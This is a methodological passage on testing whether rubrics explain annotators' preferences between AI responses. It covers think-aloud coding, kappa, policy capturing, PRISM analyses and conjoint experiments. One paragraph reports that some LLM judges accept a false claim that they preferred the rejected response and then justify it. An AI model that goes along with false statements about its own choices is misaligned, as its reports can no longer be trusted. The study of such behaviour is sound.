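To check for such effects, a study of annotators should assign some of them at random to judge the same pairs in silence, then compare how often the two groups choose, for example, the longer response or the one with headings. It can't compare accuracy, because preferences have no correct answers. If the silent group picks the longer response 60% of the time and the talking group 50%, the transcripts describe a different way of judging from the one people use in silence. With 400 independent choices in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 7 points either way. The study will need more choices if each annotator makes many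 of them, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other.

Asking people for their thoughts after each choice would avoid interfering with it, but Russo and colleagues found substantial forgetting or fabrication in these later reports for all four tasks. They used reports made during the task as the standard, so their figures depend on the accuracy of those reports. Researchers who can't record annotators' thoughts during the choice may still find reports made straight afterwards useful for discovering criteria, but should give them less weight when testing criteria.

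### Coding the transcripts

To use a transcript as evidence, researchers first split it into segments that each express one idea. For example, "This one's shorter, but I don't think that's true about cars" becomes two segments. They set aside passages where the annotator is only reading aloud. They also mark anything she says after announcing her choice, because she may be justifying it.

Two coders then independently decide which criteria each segment mentions. The coders should not know which response won or which criteria came from the model. Their list can mix the model's criteria with decoys, such as criteria generated for another dataset, and should include an "other" category. *Women's preferences for antenatal care in Tanzania* describes a simpler procedure, in which four researchers sorted people's comments under the attributes in the choice task. This works well for finding comments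 about known attributes, but coders given only the model's criteria may assign comments to criteria that don't fit.

Raw agreement between coders can be misleading because most segments don't mention any given criterion. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

p_o is the share of segments on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them says yes. Suppose two coders check 200 segments for mentions of length:

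| | Coder 2: yes | Coder 2: no |
|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: yes | 30 | 12 |
| Coder 1: no | 8 | 150 |

The two coders agree on 180 segments, so p_o is 0.90. Coder 1 says yes to 21% of the segments and coder 2 to 19%, so p_e = 0.21 × 0.19 + 0.79 × 0.81 ≈ 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, which is fairly good agreement.

Now suppose the coders are looking for mentions of tone. Both mark 2 segments, each marks 10 that the other doesn't, and neither marks the remaining 178. They again agree on 90% of the segments, but kappa is only about 0.11, so their coding of tone is of little use. Researchers should report kappa separately for each criterion, because a single average could hide a low value. A high kappa means only that the coders understood the annotators' words in the same way.

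If annotators mention a criterion much more often than they mention decoys, that is good evidence that they consider it, but rare mentions are only weak evidence that they don't. Ericsson and Simon note that people report a process less often and less fully once repetition has made it automatic. An annotator who has judged thousands of responses may react to headings without a thought that she could put into words.

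Coding by hand limits the size of these studies. In Wurgaft and colleagues' study, human coders took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to code 50 trials. At that rate, all 4,947 usable trials would have taken 816 hours. Instead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded them from transcripts made by a speech-recognition model. The coding took less than two hours and cost $74.

Claude turned each transcript into a diagram of the steps the player had considered. Two of the researchers did the same by hand for 50 trials. All seven models tested agreed with the human coders less than the humans agreed with each other, although the best models came close. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

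Using a model to code annotators' reasons is especially problematic when a model also wrote the criteria. An annotator may say only "this one's nicer", and the coding model may label this "is clearer" because it associates the two, much as the model that wrote the criteria did. Researchers can check for this by having two people code a sample by hand, then comparing the kappa between model and human with the kappa between the two people.

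Researchers should also check which choices are excluded from the analysis. Wurgaft and colleagues discarded 1,240 of 6,400 trials because the transcripts contained nothing relevant, even though an automatic voice detector checked every 20 seconds whether people were talking enough. If annotators say least about the pairs they find easy, the remaining transcripts will over-represent difficult choices and the criteria people use to make them.

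### Asking people to approve a model's criteria

Showing annotators the model's explanation and asking whether they agree is quicker and cheaper, but the explanation can influence their answer. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against 200 answers to commonsense questions. People then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The correct answer was the bedroom, and the argument against it was that many people share one.

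The arguments contained no new evidence, but they had a large effect on people's ratings. For questions about social situations, correct answers received an average rating of 3.84 when people saw an argument in favour and 2.72 when they saw an argument against. Incorrect answers received 2.81 and 1.85. Each gap is about one point on a five-point scale, even though most people can answer these questions without help.

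Palta and colleagues also compared these ratings with ones from an earlier study in which people saw no arguments. People who saw arguments in favour rated incorrect answers nearly half a point higher, but correct ones 0.26 to 0.44 points lower. The researchers suggest that readers may start to doubt an obvious answer when someone argues that it is plausible. Other differences between the two studies could have contributed to these results, but would not explain the gap between ratings given with arguments for and against, which came from the same study.

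An annotator who reads that she chose a response because it "gives concrete steps" may look for the steps, find them and agree. Her agreement would show that the explanation is plausible and that the response contains steps, but she may not have thought about the steps when she chose.

If researchers want to use approval anyway, they should collect the annotator's own reasons first. They can then mix the model's criteria with decoys that are equally true of the chosen response but are not part of the decomposition. If annotators approve 70% of the model's criteria and 65% of the decoys, they are mostly confirming that the descriptions are accurate. If they approve only 20% of the decoys, their approval is stronger evidence for the criteria, though they may still prefer the ones that sound more like good reasons.

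### Using models in place of annotators

A language model can also explain a choice, either its own or a simulated annotator's. In the same paper as the human experiment, Wu tested fifteen models as judges by calmly telling them that they had preferred the response they had rejected. When a model's earlier reasoning was still in the conversation, nine of the fifteen accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time. When the models had first stated only their choice, without reasoning, four became significantly more likely to accept it. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Some models seem to catch the error by checking it against their earlier reasoning, and will give reasons for a choice they didn't make when that reasoning is missing.

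Simulated think-alouds have a different weakness. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) compared remarks generated by GPT-4.1 with 630 remarks that ten students made while solving chemistry problems. The model received a student's previous remark and produced the next one. Its remarks were longer than the students' and followed much more closely from what had come before. After one student said only "Two atoms", the model worked through the whole problem. Giving the model more information about the problem made its remarks only slightly more like the students' and made them even more excessively coherent.

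The study covers one subject and a small group of students. Its prompts were deliberately simple, so better prompts or training on real transcripts might produce more realistic remarks. For preference pairs, though, overly coherent remarks would be especially misleading. A real annotator might say "hmm, long" and vote, while a model playing the annotator would probably weigh clarity, accuracy and completeness in full sentences. Models write the same sorts of criteria into rubrics, so the simulated transcript would match the rubric well but contain no information about the annotator.

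## Comparing the importance people state with the weights in their choices

If an annotator makes enough choices, researchers can estimate how much weight she gave each quality and compare that with how much she says she gave it. Psychologists have made this comparison since the 1960s, mostly with judgments much simpler than a choice between two AI responses.

### The lens model

Annotators can't see directly how informative a response is. They see words, numbers and headings, and form an impression from them. The psychologist Egon Brunswik described judgment this way in the 1950s. In his *lens model*, people infer a quality they can't observe from cues that they can. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the usual mathematical version, which has two equations with the same cues:

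judgment = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error

truth = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + error

Suppose readers judge how accurate some answers are, and x₁ is how confident each answer sounds. Then b₁ is how much a confident tone affects their judgments, and a₁ is how well that tone predicts actual accuracy. If b₁ is large and a₁ is close to zero, the readers are mistaking confidence for accuracy.

If the two errors are unrelated, the correlation between people's judgments and the truth is a product of three numbers:

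achievement = G × R_e × R_s.

G is the correlation between the two weighted sums, R_e is how well the cues predict the truth, and R_s is how well they predict the person's judgments. Karelaia and Hogarth collected results from 259 judgment tasks and found an average R_s of 0.80, so a weighted sum of the cues accounts for about 64% of the variation in a person's judgments at that average. The rest could come from inconsistency, unmeasured cues, or ways of combining cues that a weighted sum can't represent.

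Unmeasured cues are especially worrying with long texts. When researchers gave people the cues, the errors in the two equations correlated at 0.03 on average. When people had to find the cues themselves, as annotators do, the average was 0.13. Karelaia and Hogarth take the higher figure as a sign that people were using information the researchers had left out.

The full model applies to criteria with a right answer, such as accuracy. An overall preference has no right answer to compare it with, so only the first equation applies.

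### Estimating weights from repeated judgments

Estimating the weights in that first equation is called *policy capturing*. One person judges many cases in which the cues vary, and a regression finds the weights that best reproduce the judgments. If the person gives ratings, each weight is the expected change in the rating when one cue increases by one unit and the others stay the same. If the person picks between two responses, researchers can fit a logistic regression that predicts the choice from the differences between the responses, as Movva and colleagues did for whole datasets.

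One extra word and one extra heading are very different changes, so researchers often rescale cues by their standard deviations before comparing their weights. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* argues for keeping the original units, because weights in those units don't change when the cues become more or less correlated. The original units are therefore better for comparing the weight of length in two datasets, but comparing length with headings still requires a common scale.

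The precision of a weight depends on its standard error:

SE(b) = (s_Y / s_X) × √[(1 − R²_Y) / ((1 − R²_X)(m − k − 1))].

Here m is the number of judgments, k is the number of cues, and s_Y and s_X are the standard deviations of the judgments and the cue. R²_Y is the share of variation in the judgments that all the cues together explain, and R²_X is the share of variation in this cue that the other cues explain. If R²_X rises from 0 to 0.75, the standard error doubles, and regaining the lost precision takes about four times as many judgments. This is a serious problem for criteria such as "is informative", which tend to correlate with length.

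*A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis* (Beckstead, 2007) cites one recommendation of at least 50 judgments per person for four to ten uncorrelated cues, and another of 80 or 90. Most people can make 40 to 75 such judgments in an hour. Estimating weights from preference pairs probably takes more judgments, because a vote carries less information than a rating and the cues in real responses are correlated. A single vote from an Arena visitor provides almost no information about that person's weights.

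Researchers can wrongly conclude that people ignore a cue when they have too few judgments. Beckstead describes a study in which seven livestock experts rated the breeding quality of young pigs. The average expert appeared to use 10.1 of 11 cues based on 128 judgments of written descriptions, but only 0.9 based on 16 judgments of photographs. Many cues were more strongly related to the judgments of photographs than to the judgments of descriptions, and failed to reach statistical significance only because there were so few judgments. The original researchers had instead attributed the difference to correlations among the cues in the photographs. A criterion may therefore influence an annotator even if its weight is not statistically significant. The range of weights that fits the data is more useful than the significance test, because it shows whether the study could have detected an effect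 large enough to matter.

### Ways to compare stated and estimated weights

Researchers usually ask people to divide 100 points among the attributes or rate the importance of each one. Correlating these stated weights with the estimated ones can be misleading. Suppose an annotator divides her points among four criteria as 26, 25, 25 and 24, and the regression gives 24, 25, 25 and 26. The correlation is −1, even though the two sets of weights are almost identical and would predict nearly all the same choices.

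Harte and Koele (1995), in *A Comparison of Different Methods for the Elicitation of Attribute Weights*, found this problem in real data. In three experiments, participants evaluated many fictitious people described by a few attributes. Harte and Koele obtained weights from a statistical model, from transcripts of what participants said as they judged, and from direct questions about importance. The correlations between the three sets of weights were unstable because there were so few attributes, and understated agreement when the weights were nearly equal. All three sets predicted each participant's judgments about equally well.

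Predicting choices from stated weights can, by contrast, make poor self-knowledge look good. If people's weights are fairly similar, one annotator's stated weights will predict most of another's choices. A useful baseline is to predict each annotator's choices from other annotators' stated weights. If her own stated weights predict no better, they provide little information about what is particular to her.

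### How well people know their own weights

Early studies found that people had fairly poor insight into how they weighted cues, and that they claimed to use more cues than regressions on their judgments detected. Beckstead points out that regressions on few judgments miss cues, so some of those claims may have been true.

People also did better when they only had to recognise their weights. In two studies by Reilly and Doherty, students tried to pick out their own set of weights from among those of other students. In the first study, 7 of 11 succeeded, and in the second, 35 of 77 did. However, Reilly and Doherty replaced every non-significant weight with zero, and most students said they used the zeros to find their own set. Beckstead argues that a different threshold for significance could have changed the results considerably.

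Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, used a newer method that needs fewer choices. In each of two sessions, one or two days apart, 239 people each made 14 choices among three imaginary homes described by six attributes, such as commuting time and size. A hierarchical model estimated each person's weights by combining that person's choices with the pattern in the whole group. People then stated what percentage of their decision they thought had depended on each attribute.

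The correlation between stated and estimated weights averaged about 0.54 across the attributes. That looks modest, but neither measure was very stable. The estimated weights had a correlation of 0.47 between the two occasions, and the stated weights 0.76. If the errors in the two measures were unrelated, the highest correlation we could expect between them would be

√(0.47 × 0.76) ≈ 0.60.

The observed 0.54 is close to that limit, though the limit is rough because people's weights may have actually changed between the two days. Stated weights also predicted choices almost as well as estimated weights did. Stated weights from the first occasion predicted 81.5% of choices on the second, and estimated weights predicted 83.6%, compared with 33% for random guessing. Both predictions used people's choices to determine which level of each attribute they preferred, so the 81.5% does not come from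 stated weights alone.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for self-insight. In three studies, people made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine listed attributes, and then reported how much they had cared about each attribute. In two others, observers saw another person's choices and tried to work out that person's weights, with a bonus for accuracy. The five studies included 1,144 people. The table gives the average correlation between reported and estimated weights.

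| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reporting their own weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, excluding those who relied on one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Observers reporting someone else's weights | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |

People who relied on a single attribute had an easy task because they only had to name it. They made up about half of those choosing homes, but leaving them out lowered the averages only slightly. Most specialists would have expected lower correlations. When Morris and colleagues described the home study to 147 decision scientists, they predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80.

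The observers are the most relevant comparison for a model-written decomposition because, like a language model that reads an annotator's votes, they knew the options and the choices and had to infer the reasons. They did quite well with homes, so an outsider can recover a good deal from choices alone. But the people who made the choices did better, although nobody paid them for accuracy. They may have remembered how they decided, or they may have known more about their own tastes. Either way, asking annotators about their weights is worthwhile even when a model has already inferred them.

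People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Morris and colleagues fitted six rules to each person's choices, including relying on one attribute, counting all the relevant attributes equally, and noting only which option was better on each attribute. Between 35% and 47% of people correctly identified the rule that fitted best, compared with 17% expected from guessing. The full weighted sum fitted best for only 40% of people, so many annotators may not use finely graded weights either.

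### Why long responses may be harder to report on

These studies made self-report about as easy as possible. The table listed each attribute by name with its own value, and the later questions used the same names. Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice, and the instructions asked them to pay attention to how they were choosing. Morris and colleagues accept that people may be less aware of less explicit influences. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were not given a table that listed position as an attribute, and they denied that it had affected their choice of stockings.

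An annotator who compares two responses has to work out for herself how they differ. One may be longer, sound more confident and have more headings, but she may notice only that it seems more helpful. If researchers ask how much weight she gave to helpfulness, she can report on that impression. She may be unable to say how much of it came from the headings, because she never judged them separately.

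The researcher's task is also harder with texts. In the home study, the "size" that people reported on was the same number used in the regression. An annotator judging texts reports how important "informative" is as she understands the word, but the regression uses a word count or a language model's rating. Her stated importance could therefore differ from the regression weight even if she knew her own priorities perfectly.

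### Stated priorities and ratings in PRISM

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, published in October 2026, tests this with AI responses. It uses the PRISM data on 1,396 people, who first rated the importance of attributes of AI responses from 0 to 100. They then started conversations in which as many as four models replied to their first message, and they scored each reply on a scale from 1 to 100. This produced 29,347 usable ratings of responses from 21 models. The models date from 2023 and the median response was 57 words, so the figures may not apply to the longer responses of current models.

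The researchers calculated twelve features from the text of each response. Seven were meant to match attributes in the survey, and the survey did not cover the other five. The researchers then used a regression to compare responses to the same prompt, controlling for which model wrote each response and where it appeared on the screen. The table gives some of the results, each as the change in rating for a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature, with the other features held constant.

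| Feature of the text | Matching attribute in the survey | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the prompt | Helpful and relevant | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Freedom from cut-offs and repetition | Well written and coherent | +1.58 |
| Caution phrases | Safe | +0.05 |
| Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | Factual and informative | −0.51 |
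| Refusals and "as an AI" phrases | None | −2.14 |

The feature meant to capture "factual and informative" had a slightly negative weight, although participants gave that attribute an average importance of 88.7 out of 100.

These are averages, and the test of self-insight is whether people who care more about an attribute also reward it more. Because many participants rated almost everything as important, the researchers used relative priorities, or how far each importance rating stood above or below the person's own average. They then let the weight on each text feature depend on the priority:

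person's weight on the feature = β + γ × person's relative priority.

If people's priorities match what they reward, γ should be positive. Its average over the seven attributes was 0.09, with a standard error of 0.08, so the true average could easily be zero. If the estimate is right, a person whose priority was one standard deviation higher would add only 0.09 more rating points for each standard deviation increase in the matching feature.

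The result changed when the researchers measured the attributes through other people's perceptions. After each conversation, participants had rated their preferred response on the same attributes. The researchers averaged these ratings for each model, using different participants from those whose priorities they were testing. People who prioritised an attribute, such as factuality, generally gave higher ratings to the models that others had found strong on it. The average γ was 0.93, with a standard error of 0.23.

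A general sense that some models were better than others doesn't fully explain this. When the researchers paired each priority with other people's perceptions of a different attribute, the average fell to −0.06. When they removed the models' overall perceived quality, leaving only what was specific to each attribute, γ fell to 0.29 but was still clearly positive.

The comparison between 0.09 and 0.93 is imperfect. Ratings averaged over many people contain less noise than a count of capitalised words, and they describe whole models, while the text features describe single responses. The ratings also covered only the responses people had liked best. The researchers also tried an intermediate measure, which combined all twelve text features to best predict people's perceptions. Its γ was 0.42, but after correcting for multiple comparisons they could not reliably distinguish it from either of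 the other two values. The safest conclusion is that people's priorities can look irrelevant or fairly informative depending on how researchers measure the attributes.

### Reasons and requests

Participants also rated how important each attribute had been in choosing their preferred response. These ratings followed their perceptions of the responses more closely than the text features. On average across the attributes, when a person perceived a response as one standard deviation higher than usual on an attribute, they rated that attribute's importance about 0.55 standard deviations higher. The association with the matching text feature was 0.03, and it fell to 0.01 once the researchers accounted for perceptions.

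The questionnaire partly explains the close link. Participants rated the response and their reasons for choosing it at the same time, after the conversation, and the wording of the two sets of ratings was similar. Someone who had just rated a response as very factual might well have given that as her reason for choosing it. The stated reasons are therefore better evidence of what people thought of the responses than of what caused their choices.

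People's comments about length predicted how much weight they gave it in their choices, but their relative priorities did not detectably do so. The researchers searched the written feedback for requests for shorter or longer answers. People who asked for shorter answers more often in their other conversations gave length less weight. For each standard deviation increase in this measure, the weight was 0.78 points lower, against an average of 5.56. The association also held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations.

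This correlation comes from an exploratory analysis that used a crude search. The search detected requests for shorter answers from only 7% of participants, and it missed about four-fifths of the requests that a human coder would have found. But the correlation is consistent with the results for homes, where people could report their weights on named, concrete attributes. A study of annotators should therefore ask about observable features as well as abstract qualities. For example, asking "Would you have liked these answers to be shorter?" is more likely to reveal a preference about length than asking "How important is it that an answer is informative?"

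### When the measure causes the mismatch

In the PRISM data, people found longer responses more factual and informative, but the density of numbers and names had little relation to these impressions. One explanation, based on the lens model, is that readers use length as a cue to how informative a response is. If so, a criterion such as "is informative" can describe a real perception that comes largely from length.

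Suppose that each standard deviation of length makes a response seem half a standard deviation more informative, and that each standard deviation of perceived informativeness adds 8 rating points. Length affects ratings in no other way, and the density of facts doesn't affect them. In a regression on the text features, length would have a weight of 4 and density a weight of 0. A researcher who measured informativeness by density would reject the criterion, and might conclude that annotators who say they value informative answers are mistaken about their own preferences. If the researcher instead used readers' ratings of how informative the responses seemed, informativeness would have a weight of 8 and length would add nothing. It would be true both that these annotators prefer longer responses and that they prefer responses that seem informative.

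The explanation is plausible, but the PRISM ratings don't establish that length causes the impression. People may also have liked the extra information in longer responses. The study's measure would miss this because it is the count of numbers and names per 100 words, so a 100-word response gets the same score as a 50-word response with half as many.

Before rejecting a criterion because its weight is near zero, researchers should check how well it was measured. They can ask readers who don't know which response won to rate the responses on the criterion, then compare those ratings with the text feature or the language model's scores. If they barely agree, the near-zero weight is weak evidence about whether the annotators used the criterion. The readers shouldn't be the annotators themselves, because an annotator who already prefers a response may rate it higher on everything.

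If the readers' ratings predict the choices, the next step is to add length to the regression. If length affects choices by making responses seem more informative, it should have a large weight by itself but lose most of it once the ratings are included. If length keeps its weight, it probably affects choices in some other way, or the ratings are too noisy to capture the impression. Adding length without considering that it may shape the impression can mislead, because doing so may remove the part of perceived informativeness that comes from length and make a real influence look unimportant.

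The distinction also affects how a rubric works in training. If an LLM judge scores "is informative" by the density of facts, training will reward something that PRISM participants didn't reward. If the judge treats long responses as informative, as the participants did, training will reward length. A developer who wants neither outcome needs to know which cues the judge uses as well as which ones the annotators use.

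### Weights for individual annotators

A decomposition may describe a group or one person, and claims about one person are much harder to test. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found good evidence that people differ in what they reward. With ratings rescaled to each person's own spread, the average weight on length was 0.23, and the estimated standard deviation between people was 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people would tend to prefer shorter responses. The same person's weight also varied about as much between conversations.

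These differences exist, but the data are not enough to tell reliably who has which preference. The researchers randomly split each person's conversations into two halves and estimated the person's weights from each half. The correlation between the two sets of weights averaged 0.021 across the twelve features, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Participants had a median of six conversations, so each half usually contained about three.

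A correlation this low is consistent with the finding of stable differences, because the estimates for each person are so noisy that real differences barely raise the correlation. When the researchers simulated people whose length preferences differed by the estimated amount, with the same number of conversations each, the correlation between the two halves was only 0.044. With differences twice as large, it was still only 0.133.

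We can roughly estimate how much more data a study would need. The Spearman-Brown formula relates the reliability of a measure to its length. If three conversations give a reliability of r, then reaching a reliability of r* takes n times as many, where

n = r*(1 − r) / (r(1 − r*)).

For length, the feature on which people differed most, r = 0.044 and a target of 0.7 give an n of about 51, or roughly 150 conversations per person. A controlled study can use fewer judgments because researchers can choose pairs in which the cues vary widely and independently. Paid annotators who label hundreds of pairs may also provide enough data.

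People were much more consistent in how important they said each attribute was to their choices, with a correlation of 0.55 to 0.76 between the two halves. But someone can give the same wrong reason every time, so consistency alone doesn't show that what people report is accurate.

The noise also limits personalisation. A model that used the same weights for everyone ranked 65.8% of new pairs of responses correctly. Adding a person's stated priorities, or weights estimated from their other conversations, made no detectable difference. Adding requests about length and other written feedback raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole group, which used no personal information, raised it by 1.11.

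Hierarchical models like the one Cash and Oppenheimer used can still produce a neat set of weights for each person from a dozen choices, partly because they pull each person's weights towards the group average. The fewer choices a person makes, the stronger the pull. If an annotator has cast only ten votes, a personal profile with "prefers detailed answers" at the top may mostly reflect other annotators' choices. Unless the profile predicts her later choices better than the group's weights do, the decomposition supports claims only about annotators in general.

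## Changing one attribute at a time in conjoint experiments

Regressions on existing choices can adjust only for cues that someone has measured. Researchers can avoid this limit by randomly choosing which responses are long, so that long and short ones are about equally confident, accurate and well written on average. If people still choose the long responses more often, the cause must be the added length or something that came with it.

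### Varying several attributes at once

Randomisation can't separate features that always change together. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people talked to either an AI chatbot or a human listener. The chatbot's messages averaged 57 words, and the human listeners' messages averaged 15. The comparison can show how people respond to the chatbot as a whole, but not how much of that response is due to message length.

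Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, describe the same problem in political science. In one experiment they discuss, researchers varied the ethnicity of an immigrant in a news story by changing his face, name and country of origin together. Readers may also have drawn conclusions about his religion or education, so we can't tell from the experiment which detail affected their attitudes. Changing one detail at a time would make this clearer, but it requires a separate experiment for each detail, and people may respond differently to a detail when they see it alone.

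A *conjoint experiment* varies many attributes at once, each at random. Marketing researchers have used the method since the 1970s to learn which features people want in a product. Hainmueller and colleagues used it to study voting, asking 311 people to choose between imaginary presidential candidates described by eight attributes, such as religion, profession and age. The participants saw fewer than 3,500 of the 186,624 possible candidates. That is enough to estimate the effect of age, for example, because the analysis compares all the 75-year-olds with all the 36-year-olds, and the two groups are similar on average in every other attribute.

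### The average marginal component effect

Hainmueller and colleagues call the effect of one attribute in such an experiment its *average marginal component effect*, or AMCE. For AI responses that either cite sources or don't, it is

AMCE = average of [Y(sources, rest, opponent) − Y(no sources, rest, opponent)].

Y is 1 if a person chooses the response and 0 otherwise. "Rest" stands for the response's other attributes, and "opponent" for the competing response. The average covers everyone in the target population and every combination of other attributes and opponents, weighted by how often each combination occurs.

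Researchers can't observe one person making both choices from a fresh start, so they only ever see one of the two values of Y. Random assignment gets around this because the people who see a response with sources are similar, on average, to those who see it without. If researchers assign each attribute independently of the others, they can estimate the AMCE by subtraction:

estimated AMCE = win rate with the attribute − win rate without it.

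The estimate depends on three assumptions:

- People's choices depend only on the current pair. An annotator who has just read several responses with sources may come to expect them, so researchers should check whether the effects in people's first pairs match those in later pairs.
- It makes no difference which response appears on the left. Researchers can check this by estimating the effects separately for each side.
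- The attributes are random, and every combination that the researchers want to draw conclusions about has some chance of appearing. They can guarantee this themselves.

The method needs no assumption about how people decide. They may add up weighted scores, go by a single attribute, or stop at the first response that seems good enough. This is an advantage because many people don't use a full weighted sum, as Morris and colleagues found.

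However, the AMCE depends on which combinations appear in the experiment. Suppose that citing sources adds 10 points to the win rate of long responses and nothing to that of short ones. The AMCE of citing sources is 5 points if half the responses are long, but only 1 point if a tenth are. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend making all combinations equally likely unless there is a strong reason to do otherwise. Researchers who want to make a claim about a particular dataset have such a reason, and can match the frequencies in that dataset instead.

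### How averages hide opposite preferences

A weight from policy capturing describes how one person uses a cue, while the AMCE averages over everyone. An AMCE near zero could mean that nobody cares about sources, or that half the annotators like them and the other half dislike them just as much.

Even the sign of the AMCE can be misleading, because strong preferences count for more than weak ones. Suppose citing sources raises a response's win rate by 4 points among the 70% of annotators who slightly like sources, and lowers it by 20 points among the 30% who strongly dislike them. The AMCE is then 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 20 = −3.2 points, although most annotators like sources. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, criticise political scientists for reading AMCEs as majority preferences. A developer can still use the AMCE to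 estimate how many votes a model would gain by citing sources, since votes also reflect the strength of people's preferences, but not to claim that most people prefer responses with sources.

Researchers can look for opposite preferences by estimating the AMCE separately for different groups, such as experts and novices. They should record who belongs to which group before the experiment begins, so that the responses people see can't influence how they are grouped. They can also check whether the effects estimated for individual annotators vary more than chance would produce. With 20 pairs per person, each person's estimate has a standard error of about 16 points. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points across people, their preferences probably differ, although 20 pairs are too few to tell what each person prefers.

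### Turning a rubric into an experiment

Candidates in a conjoint experiment are usually rows in a table, so changing an attribute means changing one cell. With AI responses, researchers have to build the attributes into running text:

1. Turn each criterion into an attribute with levels that readers can recognise. "Gives concrete steps" could become a choice between specific actions and the same advice in general terms.
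2. Add the rival cues that might explain the same votes, such as length, formatting and a confident tone.
3. For each prompt, write or rewrite responses that carry different combinations of levels.
4. Ask readers who don't know the purpose of the study to rate every version on all the attributes, and on qualities that should have stayed the same, such as accuracy.
5. Draw two versions at random for each pair and put them on the screen in random order.
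6. Have annotators choose, with the same instructions as in the dataset that the rubric is meant to explain.
7. Calculate the AMCEs and compare them with the rubric's weights.

Three attributes with two levels each make eight possible versions of a response. If researchers wrote only one text for each version, an eighth of the random pairs would contain the same text twice, so they need at least two base answers to each prompt. Eight attributes would make 256 versions, but researchers only need to write the ones they draw for the pairs.

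The prompts should come from the population that the claim is about, because an attribute's effect can depend on the prompt. The observational study *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found that response length was more strongly associated with ratings when the prompt was longer. An experiment that used only one-line prompts could therefore underestimate the effect of response length.

Step 4 is the easiest to skip and the most important for text. If the readers see more steps in the version that should have them, the rewriting worked. If they also find that version more accurate, something else may have changed, perhaps because the rewriting model corrected a mistake. Higher clarity ratings are harder to interpret, since people may vote for responses with steps partly because the steps make them clearer. Researchers should correct changes unrelated to the attribute but leave those that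 naturally follow from it.

Randomised experiments on how people judge AI text seem to be rare. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) describes one in which people asked a GPT-4o chatbot for film recommendations. The researchers varied the chatbot's humour through its instructions and randomly assigned each person to a version. They measured every personality dimension in their model as well as humour, so it is possible to check whether changing the humour also changed people's other impressions of the chatbot. However, each person used only one version, so the experiment compares groups of users rather than choices between two responses.

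### A worked example with three attributes

Suppose a rubric for practical advice ranks "cites sources" first and "gives concrete steps" second, and leaves out length. Researchers test it with 400 pairs in which each response independently has or lacks sources, steps and extra length. They get these results:

| Attribute | Win rate with it | Win rate without it | AMCE | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
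| Sources | 51% | 49% | 2 points | −5 to 9 |
| Steps | 55% | 45% | 10 points | 3 to 17 |
| Extra length | 58% | 42% | 16 points | 9 to 23 |

About 400 of the 800 responses have each attribute and 400 lack it, so the standard error of each effect is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 400) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points.

The 95% interval extends about twice that far on either side. The AMCEs look smaller than the corresponding head-to-head results because both responses are long in some pairs and both short in others. If long responses win 58% of the time overall, they win 66% of the pairs in which the opponent is short.

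The rubric doesn't accurately describe what these annotators attend to. It leaves out length, which has the largest effect, and puts sources first, although their effect may be zero. The 14-point gap between length and sources is also larger than its margin of error of about 10 points. The evidence that steps matter more than sources is weaker, because that gap is only 8 points. The researchers can therefore say that sources don't belong at the top, but they can't yet rank all three attributes.

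They also can't say that sources have no effect, since the interval goes up to 9 points. The number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level is

n = ½ × (2.8 / effect)².

Detecting an effect of 10 points takes about 390 pairs, an effect of 5 points about 1,570, and an effect of 2 points 9,800. Researchers should decide in advance how small an effect they care about, because few budgets will cover 9,800 human judgments for one minor criterion. If they are interested in only one attribute, they can make the two responses differ on it in every pair, which halves the number of pairs needed.

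These figures would be right if every choice came from a different person, but one person's choices tend to resemble each other. Hainmueller and colleagues therefore recommend grouping choices by respondent when calculating standard errors. Suppose each annotator judges 20 pairs and the effect of sources varies between annotators with a standard deviation of 10 points. Detecting an average effect of 2 points would then take about 13,500 pairs instead of 9,800. Having more annotators judge fewer pairs each would bring the number back toward 9,800.

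### Correcting for inconsistent choices

In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) repeated eight published conjoint experiments with new participants. The new AMCEs were close to the originals, with a median correlation of 0.9. Individual choices were much less stable. When the first pair appeared again a few moments later with the sides switched, people made the same choice only 77% of the time on average.

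Clayton and colleagues assume that each person prefers one option but reports the other with probability τ. The noise-ceiling formula then gives 1 − τ, with one person's agreement with herself in place of the agreement between two annotators. If people repeat their choices 75% of the time, τ is about 15%. Random reversals like these pull every effect towards zero, and a simple division undoes the damage:

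corrected AMCE = observed AMCE / (1 − 2τ).

In the worked example, a τ of 15% would raise the three effects from 2, 10 and 16 points to about 3, 14 and 23, without changing their ranking. The correction also increases the standard errors by at least the same proportion, so the evidence for an effect of sources is no stronger than before.

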